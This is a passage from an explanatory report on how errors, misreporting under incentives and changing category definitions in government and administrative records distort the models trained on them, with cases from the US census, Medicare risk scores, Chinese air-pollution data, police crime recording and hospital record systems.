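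If an address in government records fails to link to the census, the census may never have collected data there, which would mean that it missed many noncitizens, or the two sources may list the same home in different forms. The records produced lower counts than the census in rural areas, mainly because many people there use post office boxes or rural route addresses, according to WHYY's *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed fifth of noncitizens*. Match rates were highest in Minnesota and several other Midwestern states and lowest in Hawaii, according to Schneider's *Simulation suggests 2020 census missed many noncitizens*.

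A successful match can still be out of date. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) notes that records for a single address may describe different groups who lived there at different times near the census date. So the larger population in the linked records probably includes people the census missed, but it could also include some who had moved away.

### Detail removed to protect privacy

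Agencies sometimes remove accurate information on purpose. If one table shows that a village has one widow under 40, and another gives the average income of widows under 40 there, anyone who knows her can learn her income. *Disclosure control* is the set of methods agencies use to prevent this.

The simplest method is *suppression*, which leaves out any count below a minimum, such as 10. Agencies often have to hide a second number, because a reader could otherwise subtract the visible counts from the total and recover the missing one.

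Suppressing small counts can badly distort a model's estimates. Suppose there are ten villages of 100 people each. Five have 4 cases of a disease and five have 12, so the true rate is 8 percent. If the agency hides every count below 10 and a developer drops the villages with missing counts, the rate appears to be 12 percent. If the developer's software reads the blanks as zeros, the rate appears to be 6 percent. The developer can avoid both mistakes by treating each blank as an unknown count from 0 to 9, but will still have very little information about the villages with few cases.

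Another method adds random *noise* to the counts. The Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census after its researchers showed that they could reconstruct individual records by combining published tables from 2010. Although the noise is random, it proportionally changes the counts of small groups most. Adding or subtracting 5 people changes the count for a town of 10,000 by 0.05 percent and the count for a minority of 20 by 25 percent. The census had already undercounted some of the same minorities.

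Researchers with approved access can sometimes use the original records in a secure facility. Outside developers usually have to work with the protected version. Weaker protection would put people in the smallest groups at the greatest risk of exposure.

### When the government's records are better

Developers can also buy data from commercial resellers. These companies collect property records from thousands of local offices, convert them to a common format and sell them to researchers, lenders and governments. Some also offer machine-learning models that counties can use to value homes for taxation. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared data from two of the largest resellers, ATTOM and Cotality, with the records of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county listed 153,044 ordinary sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2021.

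Twelve percent of these sales had no match in ATTOM's data, and 15 percent had none in Cotality's. Some were missing altogether. The resellers had misfiled many others, for example by recording a house as a condominium or an ordinary sale as a foreclosure. A small share failed to match only because the addresses or dates differed too much.

About 1.5 percent of the sales that did match had a reseller price more than 5 percent away from the county's, and the typical error was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. In more than half of these cases, the reseller's price was two thirds of the county's. Typing errors are unlikely to produce the same ratio so often. Smith and colleagues suspect that the resellers calculated missing prices from local transfer taxes and sometimes used the wrong rate. If a town charges 0.2 percent, a $300,000 sale produces $600 in tax. A reseller who assumes a rate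 of 0.3 percent would calculate a price of $200,000. One of the two companies confirmed that it sometimes estimates prices from taxes.

When the county and a reseller disagreed about a price, the county was usually right. The researchers checked a random sample of 37 disagreements for each reseller against the deeds, which supported the county in 36 of the disagreements with ATTOM and 33 of those with Cotality. From this they calculate that at least 99.8 percent of the county's prices are accurate. They assume the county is right whenever a reseller agrees with it, which is not certain because the resellers get much of their data from the county.

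Checking Cotality's sale prices against those of ATTOM, the other reseller, would have missed most of the errors. About three quarters of the sales that one reseller had priced wrongly were also wrong in the other's data, and the two wrong prices were almost always identical. A likely reason is that a US regulator had ordered Cotality to share data with ATTOM. If one reseller copied a price from the other, a match between them does not independently confirm it.

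The errors were also hard to see in the median price, which was $270,000 in the county's records, $275,000 in ATTOM's and $280,000 in Cotality's. But they changed estimates of how much the county overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones when it sets property taxes. ATTOM's data generally overstated this unfairness, while Cotality's understated it on two of the three usual measures.

Cook County publishes unusually good data, though Smith and colleagues found similar problems with the resellers' records for New York City and Philadelphia. Government records also capture home sales unusually well, because a sale produces a legal document and the buyer has a strong interest in making sure the county files it. Undeclared income is harder to capture because hardly anyone has a similar interest in reporting it.

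### Gaps in the independent measures

The independent measures share some of the records' gaps. In the district with an estimated 1,000 residents, suppose another 100 people avoid both the census and the interviewers. The true population is 1,100, but the calculation still gives 1,000 because these people appear in neither source.

The Post-Enumeration Survey found that the census had missed 2.79 percent of children under five. Demographic Analysis, a separate check that relies heavily on birth and death records, put the figure at 5.4 percent. The survey's figure may be lower because parents who leave a baby off the census form also forget to mention the baby to an interviewer. The administrative records are probably the better guide here, since nearly every birth in the United States produces a certificate.

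For adults aged 18 to 29, the survey found an undercount, while most versions of Demographic Analysis found an overcount. One possible reason is that the survey leaves out college dormitories. It also leaves out nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska. Demographic Analysis has to estimate immigration, and its result for the whole country ranges from an overcount of 0.22 percent to an undercount of 1.21 percent, depending on its assumptions. The crime survey does not interview homeless people or prisoners, who are often victims of crime.

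A developer who knew exactly how many Hispanic residents the census missed would still not know whether they were sicker or poorer than those it counted, and the error in Meng's formula depends on that difference.

Many countries have much less data to check their records against. About half of the Pacific countries' submissions on deaths did not include a national total, so analysts divided by United Nations estimates instead. The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 17* (2026) reports that 31 countries or areas held no census between 2015 and 2024, 14 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Cuts to foreign aid in early 2025 then slowed statistical work in countries that had depended on that aid.

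## Records distorted by targets, payments and penalties

Some errors in administrative records are accidents, as when a census taker overlooks a baby, but others benefit someone. A school that receives a grant for each pupil gains money by listing children who never attend, and a mayor whose promotion depends on clean air benefits from a low pollution reading. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described this pattern in the 1970s, and social scientists now call it *Campbell's law*: the more decisions depend on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor.

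A school judged by its test results might teach only what the test covers. The scores would then be correct but would reveal less about what pupils know. A teacher might also change pupils' answers, which would make the scores false. Only the second is misreporting, but both weaken the link between scores and knowledge that a model trained on the scores would rely on.

Misreporting is hard to prove from the records alone because people who alter a number usually choose a plausible one. Researchers can compare the records with a measure that isn't tied to payments, or look for a suspicious cluster of values on the rewarded side of a cutoff. When machines replace manual measurement, researchers can also check whether the numbers jump.

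### Pupils, vaccinations and economic growth

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared official school enrolment in African countries with household surveys. Unlike schools, which may gain from exaggerating enrolment, families earn nothing by doing so in a survey. According to *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, a summary by the Center for Global Development, the comparison covered 46 surveys in 21 countries. Enrolment rose about a third more in the official figures than in the surveys, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. There was no such difference outside Africa.

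Official enrolment was 2.4 percentage points above the survey figure before several governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a central grant for each pupil. Afterwards the gap grew by roughly 10 points. The timing suggests that schools over-reported enrolment to get more grant money, since they had little to gain from reporting extra pupils to the ministry as long as parents paid. Free schooling also attracts real pupils, but those children should appear in the surveys too. Some of the gap could still be honest error, for example if a school keeps a child on its list for months after the child drops out.

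Vaccination records offer a clearer test, because governments were paid for only some vaccines. From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, based on the governments' own counts. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* uses 91 surveys from 41 African countries to compare official and surveyed coverage before and after 2000, with measles vaccination as the comparison. If record-keeping had become worse in general, the measles figures should have drifted too. Sandefur and Glassman attribute a 5 percent overestimate of coverage to the payments.

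The payments cannot explain every gap in vaccination records. In more recent surveys, official coverage has exceeded surveyed coverage by about as much for other vaccines as for this one. Gavi had also dropped the scheme by 2014, according to *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston, 2014).

Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misreported vaccinations to donors, while schools misled governments about enrolment. A ministry could therefore publish its enrolment data carefully and still pass on false numbers.

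Reported economic growth can't be checked against a household survey, but it can be compared with the light that satellites record at night. Light increases with economic activity and is hard for a government to fake. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared changes in light with changes in reported gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 4 percent would be reported as 5.4 percent.

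The gap could also arise if autocracies have different economies, which produce less light for the same growth. Martinez adjusts for many such differences, but the timing of the gap is better evidence against this explanation. In an earlier version, Martinez found that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country stopped qualifying for foreign aid. Differences in industry or street lighting would be unlikely to follow that schedule. The estimate is an average across many governments, so it can't establish whether a particular country's figure is false.

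### Air pollution readings in China

Chinese cities used to measure their own air and send the results to the central government. A day with a pollution index below 100 counted as a "blue-sky day". Under the rules for 2006 to 2010, a city earned no points for air quality if fewer than 30 percent of its days qualified, and the full 20 points if more than 85 percent did. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point. Points mattered for officials' careers, so officials had a good reason to lower readings that were just above the cutoff.

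*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for this distortion in daily air pollution data from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. Weather and traffic vary gradually, so days just below the cutoff should be about as common as days just above it. In about half the cities, the number of days dropped sharply just above the cutoff for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide). There was no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day qualified.

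Cities could also reach the target honestly by closing factories or banning cars when the air was bad. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such measures would move many days below the cutoff without leaving a sharp break, because no official controls pollution that precisely. They still call their findings suggestive. The altered index did retain some information about air quality. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* (2012) reports a similar break in 37 large cities, but also finds that the index correlated with visibility and satellite measurements of haze.

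This test would miss a city that took 30 percent off every reading, because that would leave no break at the cutoff. The switch to automatic monitoring let researchers look for that kind of misreporting too. Before the switch, local bureaus could leave out dirty hours or write down a lower number. In 2013 and 2014, most large cities moved to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time, but the instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same.

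*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level reported afterwards, but satellite measurements of haze did not jump. Stricter rules on how many hours a station had to measure each day took effect at the same time, but the researchers found that these did not cause the increase. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6 percent, which fits the incentive to underreport PM10, since PM10 almost always determined a city's index.

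Not every city seems to have misreported. Among 74 cities with good data around the switch, Greenstone and colleagues found a statistically clear increase in 33, and in 12 cities the estimated increase was above 75 micrograms. Increases tended to be larger in poorer cities and cities with dirtier air, so a model trained on the older readings would learn from data with the largest errors in the most polluted places.

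### Medicare Advantage, where a model sets the payment

In the United States, a prediction model itself creates the incentive. Medicare is the public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. Almost 35 million people were in these private plans in 2025, according to Healthcare Dive.

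If insurers received the same amount for every member, they would try to enrol only healthy people. The government therefore gives each person a *risk score*, which predicts their medical costs relative to the average. The score is roughly the sum of a weight for the person's age and sex and a weight for each serious condition that a doctor recorded in the previous year.

Until 2023, diabetes without complications added about 0.1 to the score of a typical older person living at home, and diabetes with a chronic complication added about 0.3. If a score of 1 brings an insurer $12,000 a year, recording the complication brings in about $2,400 more a year, even though the patient's health and treatment may be the same.

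The government estimates these weights from the records of traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to write down every condition because diagnoses do not affect most of their payments. Private insurers have a strong reason to find more diagnoses, and they can send nurses to members' homes or search old charts for conditions that nobody entered. The model's own use has therefore caused a distribution shift. If doctors in traditional Medicare record a complication mainly when it is severe, the weight reflects the cost of severe cases, and the government then pays insurers that amount for mild ones.

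High scores in private plans could also mean that their members are sicker. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, separated the two explanations by looking at the average score of everyone in an area, whatever their insurance. Suppose a county has 1,000 older residents with an average score of 1, and 200 of them move to private plans. If both systems record diagnoses the same way, the county's average stays at 1, however healthy or sick those 200 people are. If the 200 are typical and their new plans raise their scores by 10 percent, the county's average rises to 1.02.

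Geruso and Layton found that average scores rose as private plans gained members, and that worsening health did not explain the increase. They estimated that people in private plans received scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The highest scores came from plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned plans, according to UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015).

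This method can separate differences in how diagnoses are recorded from differences in how sick people are, but it can't distinguish invented diagnoses from real ones that traditional Medicare would have overlooked. The distinction hardly matters for the government's budget, because the government pays more for the same person either way. It matters a great deal to a developer who wants to predict diabetes, because real diagnoses from an old chart would improve the training data and invented ones would damage it.

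Geruso advised regulators to give less weight to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate. A revised model called V28, which the government began phasing in in 2024, partly takes this approach. Many diagnosis codes no longer count towards the score, and diabetes has the same weight with or without complications. Such changes can make a model less accurate as well as harder to manipulate. Patients with complications cost more on average, so a plan that attracts many of them may now receive too little.

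A separate rule cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9 percent. This roughly cancels the gain for a plan that inflates its scores by 6 percent, but a plan that inflates them by 16 percent still ends up with scores about 9 percent too high.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will still spend 14 percent, or $76 billion, more on members of private plans in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. The figure includes the effect of *favourable selection*, which occurs when people who join private plans cost less than their scores predict even if every diagnosis is right. MedPAC notes that the available data are often insufficient to separate the causes. The estimate is lower than the previous year's, which MedPAC's researchers attribute to the revised model, according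 to Healthcare Dive.

The size of the coding effect is disputed. In *MedPAC*, a memo from a group that campaigns for the private plans, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the federal agency that runs Medicare, which puts the difference in coding at only 1.5 to 2 percent. The 14 percent figure also includes selection, so the two are not directly comparable, but Buck presents the leaders' figure as much smaller than MedPAC's own estimate for coding.

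### Inflated records and better ones

Pressure on a number can also improve the record, as crime figures in England and Wales illustrate. In 2014, the police inspectorate, then called HMIC, checked whether officers had recorded the crimes people reported to them. The inspectors were concerned that performance targets encouraged police forces to keep the numbers low. HMIC's *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014) estimated that police failed to record 19 percent of reported crimes, more than 800,000 a year, and 33 percent of reported violent crimes. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found 664 wrong, including over 200 concerning rape.

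These errors all make crime look lower, as they would if police were hiding it. But the inspectors searched for hard evidence of dishonesty and found relatively little. They mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who did not know the rules. Several forces did admit that targets had distorted their recording in the past. In the inspectorate's online survey of officers and staff, a fifth said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record certain crimes, according to Channel 4 News (2014). The inspection did not compare forces under strong and weak pressure, so we can't tell from it how many of the missing crimes were due to targets.

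Regular inspections then gave forces a reason to record more. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, by the same inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces recorded 94.8 percent of reported crimes in 2023–25. It also found that 2.3 percent of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, including some that officers had recorded just in case. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that several forces and the inspectorate said fear of a bad inspection could lead to such over-recording.

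The regulator withdrew official accreditation from police recorded crime statistics in 2014. Except for homicide, they still lack it, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). Police Professional's *Every force assigned a performance level under new HMICFRS system* (2026) describes new government targets for police forces, including for response times. These targets give forces a reason to care what arrival time an officer records, although they do not directly reward a low crime count.

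Better recording can distort a model's predictions as badly as worse recording. The inspectorate estimated that police recorded 66.9 percent of reported violent crimes in 2014 and 93.6 percent in 2023–25. If the public had reported the same number of violent crimes in both periods, the police files would still contain 40 percent more of them in the later one. A model trained on both periods could therefore predict a rise in violent crime when only the recording had improved.

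Comparing records with another source can help distinguish improvement from inflation. If African schools had only become better at listing their pupils, official enrolment should have moved closer to the survey figures, but it was already higher and moved further away. In China, the satellite measurements ruled out a sudden change in the air itself. The police inspectors checked crime records against what the public had reported, so they could count both the crimes that were missing and those that should not have been recorded. For Medicare, a similar check would require comparing insurers' diagnoses with patients' charts, which can also be wrong.

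### What a model learns from such records

A model trained on these records learns a mixture of what happened and how people chose to report it. Researchers have measured the consequences in a model the government uses for Medicare, although they disagree on the size. The evidence from China is less direct. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on particle readings taken after China automated its monitoring, together with satellite and weather data, and used it to estimate what the earlier readings should have been. The estimates averaged 29 percent above the official figures. This method assumes that haze, weather and particles were related in the same way before automation as after it.

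Had the researchers also trained a network on the old official readings, it would presumably have learned pollution levels that were much too low, and testing it on other old readings would not have revealed the error. A model that used a city's income as a feature would probably have underestimated pollution most in poor cities, where misreporting was worse. Ghanem and Zhang found that suspicious readings were more common on clear days with little wind, so a model that used the weather might have learned that such days were cleaner than they were.

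The studies of enrolment, vaccination, GDP and crime records measured faults in the data but did not train a model on them, so any effect on a model is inferred. The severity of that effect depends partly on who exaggerates. If only schools short of money inflated their enrolment figures, a model trained on those figures would wrongly predict growth at those schools, and a ministry that used its forecasts might build classrooms that are not needed.

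## Definitions and categories that change over time

Changes in categories can mislead a model even when a dataset includes everyone and contains no false entries. Officials may adopt a new code list that sorts the same facts differently, or a government may change the official definition of a category. An office may replace the system its staff use to record cases. The public may also come to understand a category differently, so people answer the same question differently than before. All four kinds of change have happened to large American datasets since 2000.

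### New codes for diagnoses and origins

On 1 October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched from one list of diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, to another, ICD-10-CM. The number of codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. Medicare and private insurers use these codes to decide what to pay, so most American medical datasets that span the switch have a break in their diagnosis codes on that day.

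Many of the new codes only add detail, such as whether an injury is on the left or the right, and a developer can usually drop that detail without losing much. But some definitions also changed. A heart attack counted as acute for eight weeks under the old list and counts for four under the new one. A patient who returned to hospital six weeks after a heart attack would have had it recorded as acute in September 2015 but as old in October. Recorded hospital stays involving opioids also rose more in the quarter of the switch than in the quarters before it, though drug use probably did not change that abruptly.

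The multiracial share of the US population rose from 2.9 percent in the 2010 census to 10.2 percent in the 2020 census, although the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey had put it at only 3.4 percent in 2019. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, attribute most of the rise to changes in how the bureau asked about race and coded the answers. For the first time, the form asked people who marked "white" or "black" to write in their origins. Software then compared up to six origins with the race the person had marked. If someone marked only "white" and wrote "Argentina", the software added "some other race", because the bureau did not code Argentina as a white origin. A person who marked "white" and wrote "South African" was counted as both white and black.

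The multiracial count grew from 9 million to 33.8 million, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026). Hispanic people accounted for about 70 percent of that growth, with the number of them classified as multiracial rising from 3.0 million to 20.3 million. The multiracial count rose by almost 700 percent among people aged 65 and over, and by much less among younger people. Births and changing identities could also have raised the count, but they should mostly affect the young.

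Starr and Pao could not measure the effect of the recoding directly, because the bureau has not published the counts that its old rules would have produced. Instead, they compared the yearly survey's results from 2019 and 2021, before and after it adopted the new methods. The number of Hispanic people in the "white alone" category fell by about two thirds. The software and the new question were introduced together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The bureau agrees that its methods explain a substantial share of the increase but considers them an improvement. Starr and Pao think the software overrides people's own answers and conflates where their ancestors lived with how they identify.

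A model that uses race as a feature, or a fairness check that compares racial groups, can give misleading results when the rules for assigning people to racial categories change. Suppose a file lists 1,000 white people, of whom 800 are non-Hispanic with an illness rate of 10 percent and 200 are Hispanic with a rate of 20 percent. The overall rate for white people is 12 percent. If new software moves all 200 Hispanic people to another category, the rate drops to 10 percent, and white people appear to have become healthier.

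### The 2024 standard for race and ethnicity

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget replaced the standard for race and ethnicity categories that federal agencies had used since 1997 (OMB, 2024). The new standard combines the formerly separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, adds a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, and requires more detailed answers (Census Bureau, *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey*, 2024).

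Starr and Pao report that when the bureau tested a combined question in 2015, about 70 percent of Hispanic people chose only "Hispanic". Nineteen percent identified as white alone, compared with about half when the form asked two questions. Across the whole population, the share in "some other race", alone or with another race, fell from 10.2 to 1.5 percent.

Agencies are now unsure which standard to prepare for. Their plans for adopting the new race categories were originally due in September 2025, but OMB moved the deadline to March 2026 (OMB, 2025) and then to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Agencies have until September 2029 to change their forms, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. But New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that officials were considering not using the new categories. In May 2026 the Census Bureau abandoned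 its plan to introduce them in the 2027 American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 categories, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

In September 2026 the bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the once-a-decade census. It could take the information from existing government records instead, but Contreras notes that the bureau has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the census could no longer provide an independent check on the race data in those records.

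The Census Bureau's proposal, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would also redefine who counts as a resident of a state. The bureau changed that definition in 1970, during the Vietnam War, when it assigned soldiers stationed overseas to their home states, and again in 1990, when it did the same for all of the Defense Department's overseas employees. The new rule was not yet final in mid-November 2026, but Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the government to adopt it largely as written. Noncitizens would then no longer count when Congress divides its seats among the states.

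### When people change their answers

Counts can also shift while the form and the codes stay much the same. The census let people mark more than one race in both 2000 and 2010. Over that decade the multiracial count rose by more than 50 percent, even after a correction for an overcount in 2000, and it rose most among the young. Some of this growth came from births to parents of different races. Starr and Pao also cite research that followed individuals from one census to the next and found that some had changed their answers.

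Changes in how people identify themselves are the hardest to correct. When an agency adopts a new code list, a developer can look up its start date and what each old code became. A shift in self-identification has no announced start date, and no table can translate the old answers because the codes are the same. The best evidence comes from linking the same person's answers over time, which is only possible for people who appear in both the earlier and later files.

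### The FBI's new crime reporting system

For decades, police departments sent the FBI summary counts of crime that included only the most serious offence in each incident. If a robber also damaged a car, only the robbery counted. The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), accepts up to ten offences per incident and distinguishes 81 kinds instead of 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Law Enforcement Agencies' Transition* (2025). On 1 January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the old format.

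Some departments feared that counting more offences per incident would make crime appear to rise. Researchers who compared the two systems have mostly found similar counts, especially in larger or higher-crime places. The bigger problem was that thousands of departments did not switch in time. Many needed new software, and one South Carolina department with 101 officers received a quote of up to $200,000.

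The FBI's old crime reporting system typically covered 98 percent of the population, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Completeness*. In 2021, departments using the new system covered only 65.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Variance Estimation*. If crime had stayed the same and the missing departments had been typical, the raw total would have dropped by about a third. So few departments had reported that the FBI withheld its national figures for some quarters of 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*.

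Reporting varied widely by state. The Marshall Project's *See If Police in Your State Reported Crime Data to the FBI* (2022) found that 17 states had nearly perfect participation in 2022, while fewer than 10 percent of departments in Florida and Pennsylvania sent their data. Li and Ricard (2024) also count 24 percent of departments as having sent data for some months of 2022 but not all twelve. Unless a developer checks for this, a town that reported for six months will seem to have had half as much crime as it did.

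Participation recovered largely because the FBI started accepting the old format again in 2022. Participating departments covered 95.6 percent of the population in 2024 and 96.2 percent in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). NIBRS alone covers nearly 90 percent, according to News From The States' *Preliminary FBI data shows sharp drop in violent crime*. Because participation barely changed between 2024 and 2025, it is unlikely to explain much of the 9.3 percent fall in violent crime that the FBI estimates for 2025. Comparisons with 2021 are much less reliable, because the increase in participation would have raised the raw total by nearly half between 2021 and 2024 even if crime had not changed.

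### A hospital that replaced its software

Unlike these cases, an older experiment shows how a change of system affects a trained model. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used records of 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The models used data from each patient's first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and, separately, whether the stay would last more than three days.

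In 2008 a hospital replaced its record system, and nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. A model trained on the older records would have learned what a high value under code 211 means. After the switch, the column for code 211 was always empty, so every new patient appeared to have no heart rate measurement.

The public version of this dataset hides the real dates to protect patients, so researchers had usually trained and tested models on all the years mixed together. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the year of each stay, which let them retrain each model every year on all earlier records and test it on the next year's patients. They measured performance by the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists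 how far each model's performance fell from its first test year to its worst later year.

| Model | Largest fall, original codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network that tracks missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For the grouped version, the researchers used clinical expertise to sort 181 measurements into 68 medical concepts. Both heart rate codes went into one group, and several ways of measuring blood sugar went into another. This restored most of the lost performance. For predictions of long stays, it cut the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic grouping based on the codes' descriptions helped only some models. Yearly retraining on the original codes helped little at first because most of the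 training records still came from the old system. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data.

The usual test on mixed years would have hidden much of this. With the original codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on that test but averaged 0.76 on future patients. With the grouped codes, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

These models are old now, and the groups fit only this hospital's database. Another hospital would need its own experts to build its own groups. A newer language model could read the words "heart rate" instead of the code, which might make the switch harmless for that variable, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it would.

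### One old code, several new ones

Grouping works well when two codes mean the same thing, but it is harder when a category splits. Stark and colleagues give an example from Sweden's industry codes, which changed in 2007. Three old codes for telephone networks, broadcasting and cable television became one, "wired telecommunications activities". A crosswalk can easily combine the old figures, but it can't divide the new ones among the old codes. The change also split the old code 37100, "recycling of metal waste and scrap", into four codes.

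Suppose a developer wants to predict employment in metal recycling. In this invented example, 1,000 people worked under the old code in 2006, and the new codes have these numbers in 2010:

| New code | Workers in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Dismantling of car wrecks | 250 |
| Dismantling of electric and electronic equipment | 250 |
| Dismantling of other wrecks | 100 |
| Recovery of sorted materials | 600 |

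One reasonable crosswalk adds up all four new codes, because they all replaced the old one. Employment then rises from 1,000 to 1,200, or 20 percent. But "sorted materials" could also include paper and plastic, which the old code did not cover. A more cautious developer might leave that code out, and employment then falls to 600, or by 40 percent. If half of the 600 workers left out recycle metal, the right figure is 900, a fall of 10 percent. Depending on which crosswalk the developer chose, a model trained on the resulting series would learn that the industry is growing or that it is shrinking sharply.

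### Double coding, recent data and text

An agency can estimate what share of the 600 belongs in the old category by *double coding*, which means assigning both an old and a new code to the same cases for a while. If staff double-coded a random sample of 100 of these workers and 50 turned out to recycle metal, the true share would probably be between 40 and 60 percent. The estimated fall in employment would then be between 4 and 16 percent, which is imprecise but has the right sign. The estimated share can go out of date if paper recycling later grows faster than metal recycling.

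Double coding takes a lot of work when someone has to read each file twice, as with hospital charts. It takes much less when the original answers still exist and software does the coding. The Census Bureau could run its old rules on the 2020 answers without contacting anyone. It published a crosswalk between the 2010 and 2020 race codes, but the crosswalk does not show how many people the software moved to a different category.

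A developer can also avoid the problem by training only on records made after the change. The Danish model of life histories used data from 2008 to 2015, a period short enough that its developers did not have to deal with changing codes. How much the loss of older records matters depends on the task. In the hospital study, models with grouped codes barely improved as the training data grew tenfold, so dropping the oldest records would have made little difference. But a model that connects people's schooling with their income 20 years later can't be trained on only the last five years of records. And right after a change, when the old model performs worst, there are hardly any new records to train on.

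Stark and colleagues kept the long history by writing the codes out as text. A language model can then detect that "recycling of metal waste and scrap" and "dismantling of car wrecks" are related, which the numbers 37100 and 38311 don't show. All the models together took only about 160 hours on one graphics processor. The best language model scored 0.47 on a measure of how well a model identifies people who will move, compared with 0.41 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.14 for guessing.

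These scores do not establish that text solves the problem of changing codes. Stark and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the original codes. They also chose their test group at random from the same population and years as the training data, so the training data included many biographies with both sets of descriptions. A stricter test would be to train a model only on biographies from before 2007 and test it on later ones.

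Text descriptions don't help when the wording stays the same but the rule behind it changes. A language model given "acute heart attack" in a 2014 record and a 2016 record can't infer from those words that the first could refer to an attack seven weeks earlier and the second could not. Someone has to have documented the rule change, and the developer has to include that documentation.

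## Experiments that train models on government records

In the Boston hospital study, researchers gave the same models two versions of the same patient records, one with the original codes and one with grouped codes. Nothing else differed, so the codes must have caused the gap in performance. In a *controlled comparison* like this one, researchers change the data or the label, keep everything else fixed and see how the predictions change. They can seldom make such a comparison between models that agencies already use, because those models usually differ in their data, labels and software all at once.

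The hard part of these experiments is deciding which predictions are better, because researchers can't check a prediction against crimes the police never learned of. They can instead estimate the truth from a survey, simulate a city in which they know about every crime, or choose a well-documented outcome, such as a birth.

| Experiment | What the model learns from | What researchers treat as the truth | Source of that truth |
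|---|---|---|---|
| Drug crime in Oakland | Police records | Drug use | Estimated from a survey |
| Crime in Bogotá | Crimes that victims report | All crimes | Simulated |
| Extra care for US patients | Cost of care | Chronic illness | Observed |
| Reoffending in a US county | New arrests | New offences | Simulated |
| Income in US states | Survey answers from one state or year | Survey answers from another | Observed |
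| Dutch births | Registers or a survey | Births | Observed |

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a predictive policing algorithm to records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm, published by PredPol, a large American vendor, is based on models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes another nearby more likely. Every day it uses the times and places of recorded crimes to predict the next day's crime in each square of a city map, and it flags the squares with the highest predictions for extra patrols.

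Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime really happens by combining a national survey on drug use with a *synthetic population*, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

The algorithm reproduced this pattern. Over 2011, it would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

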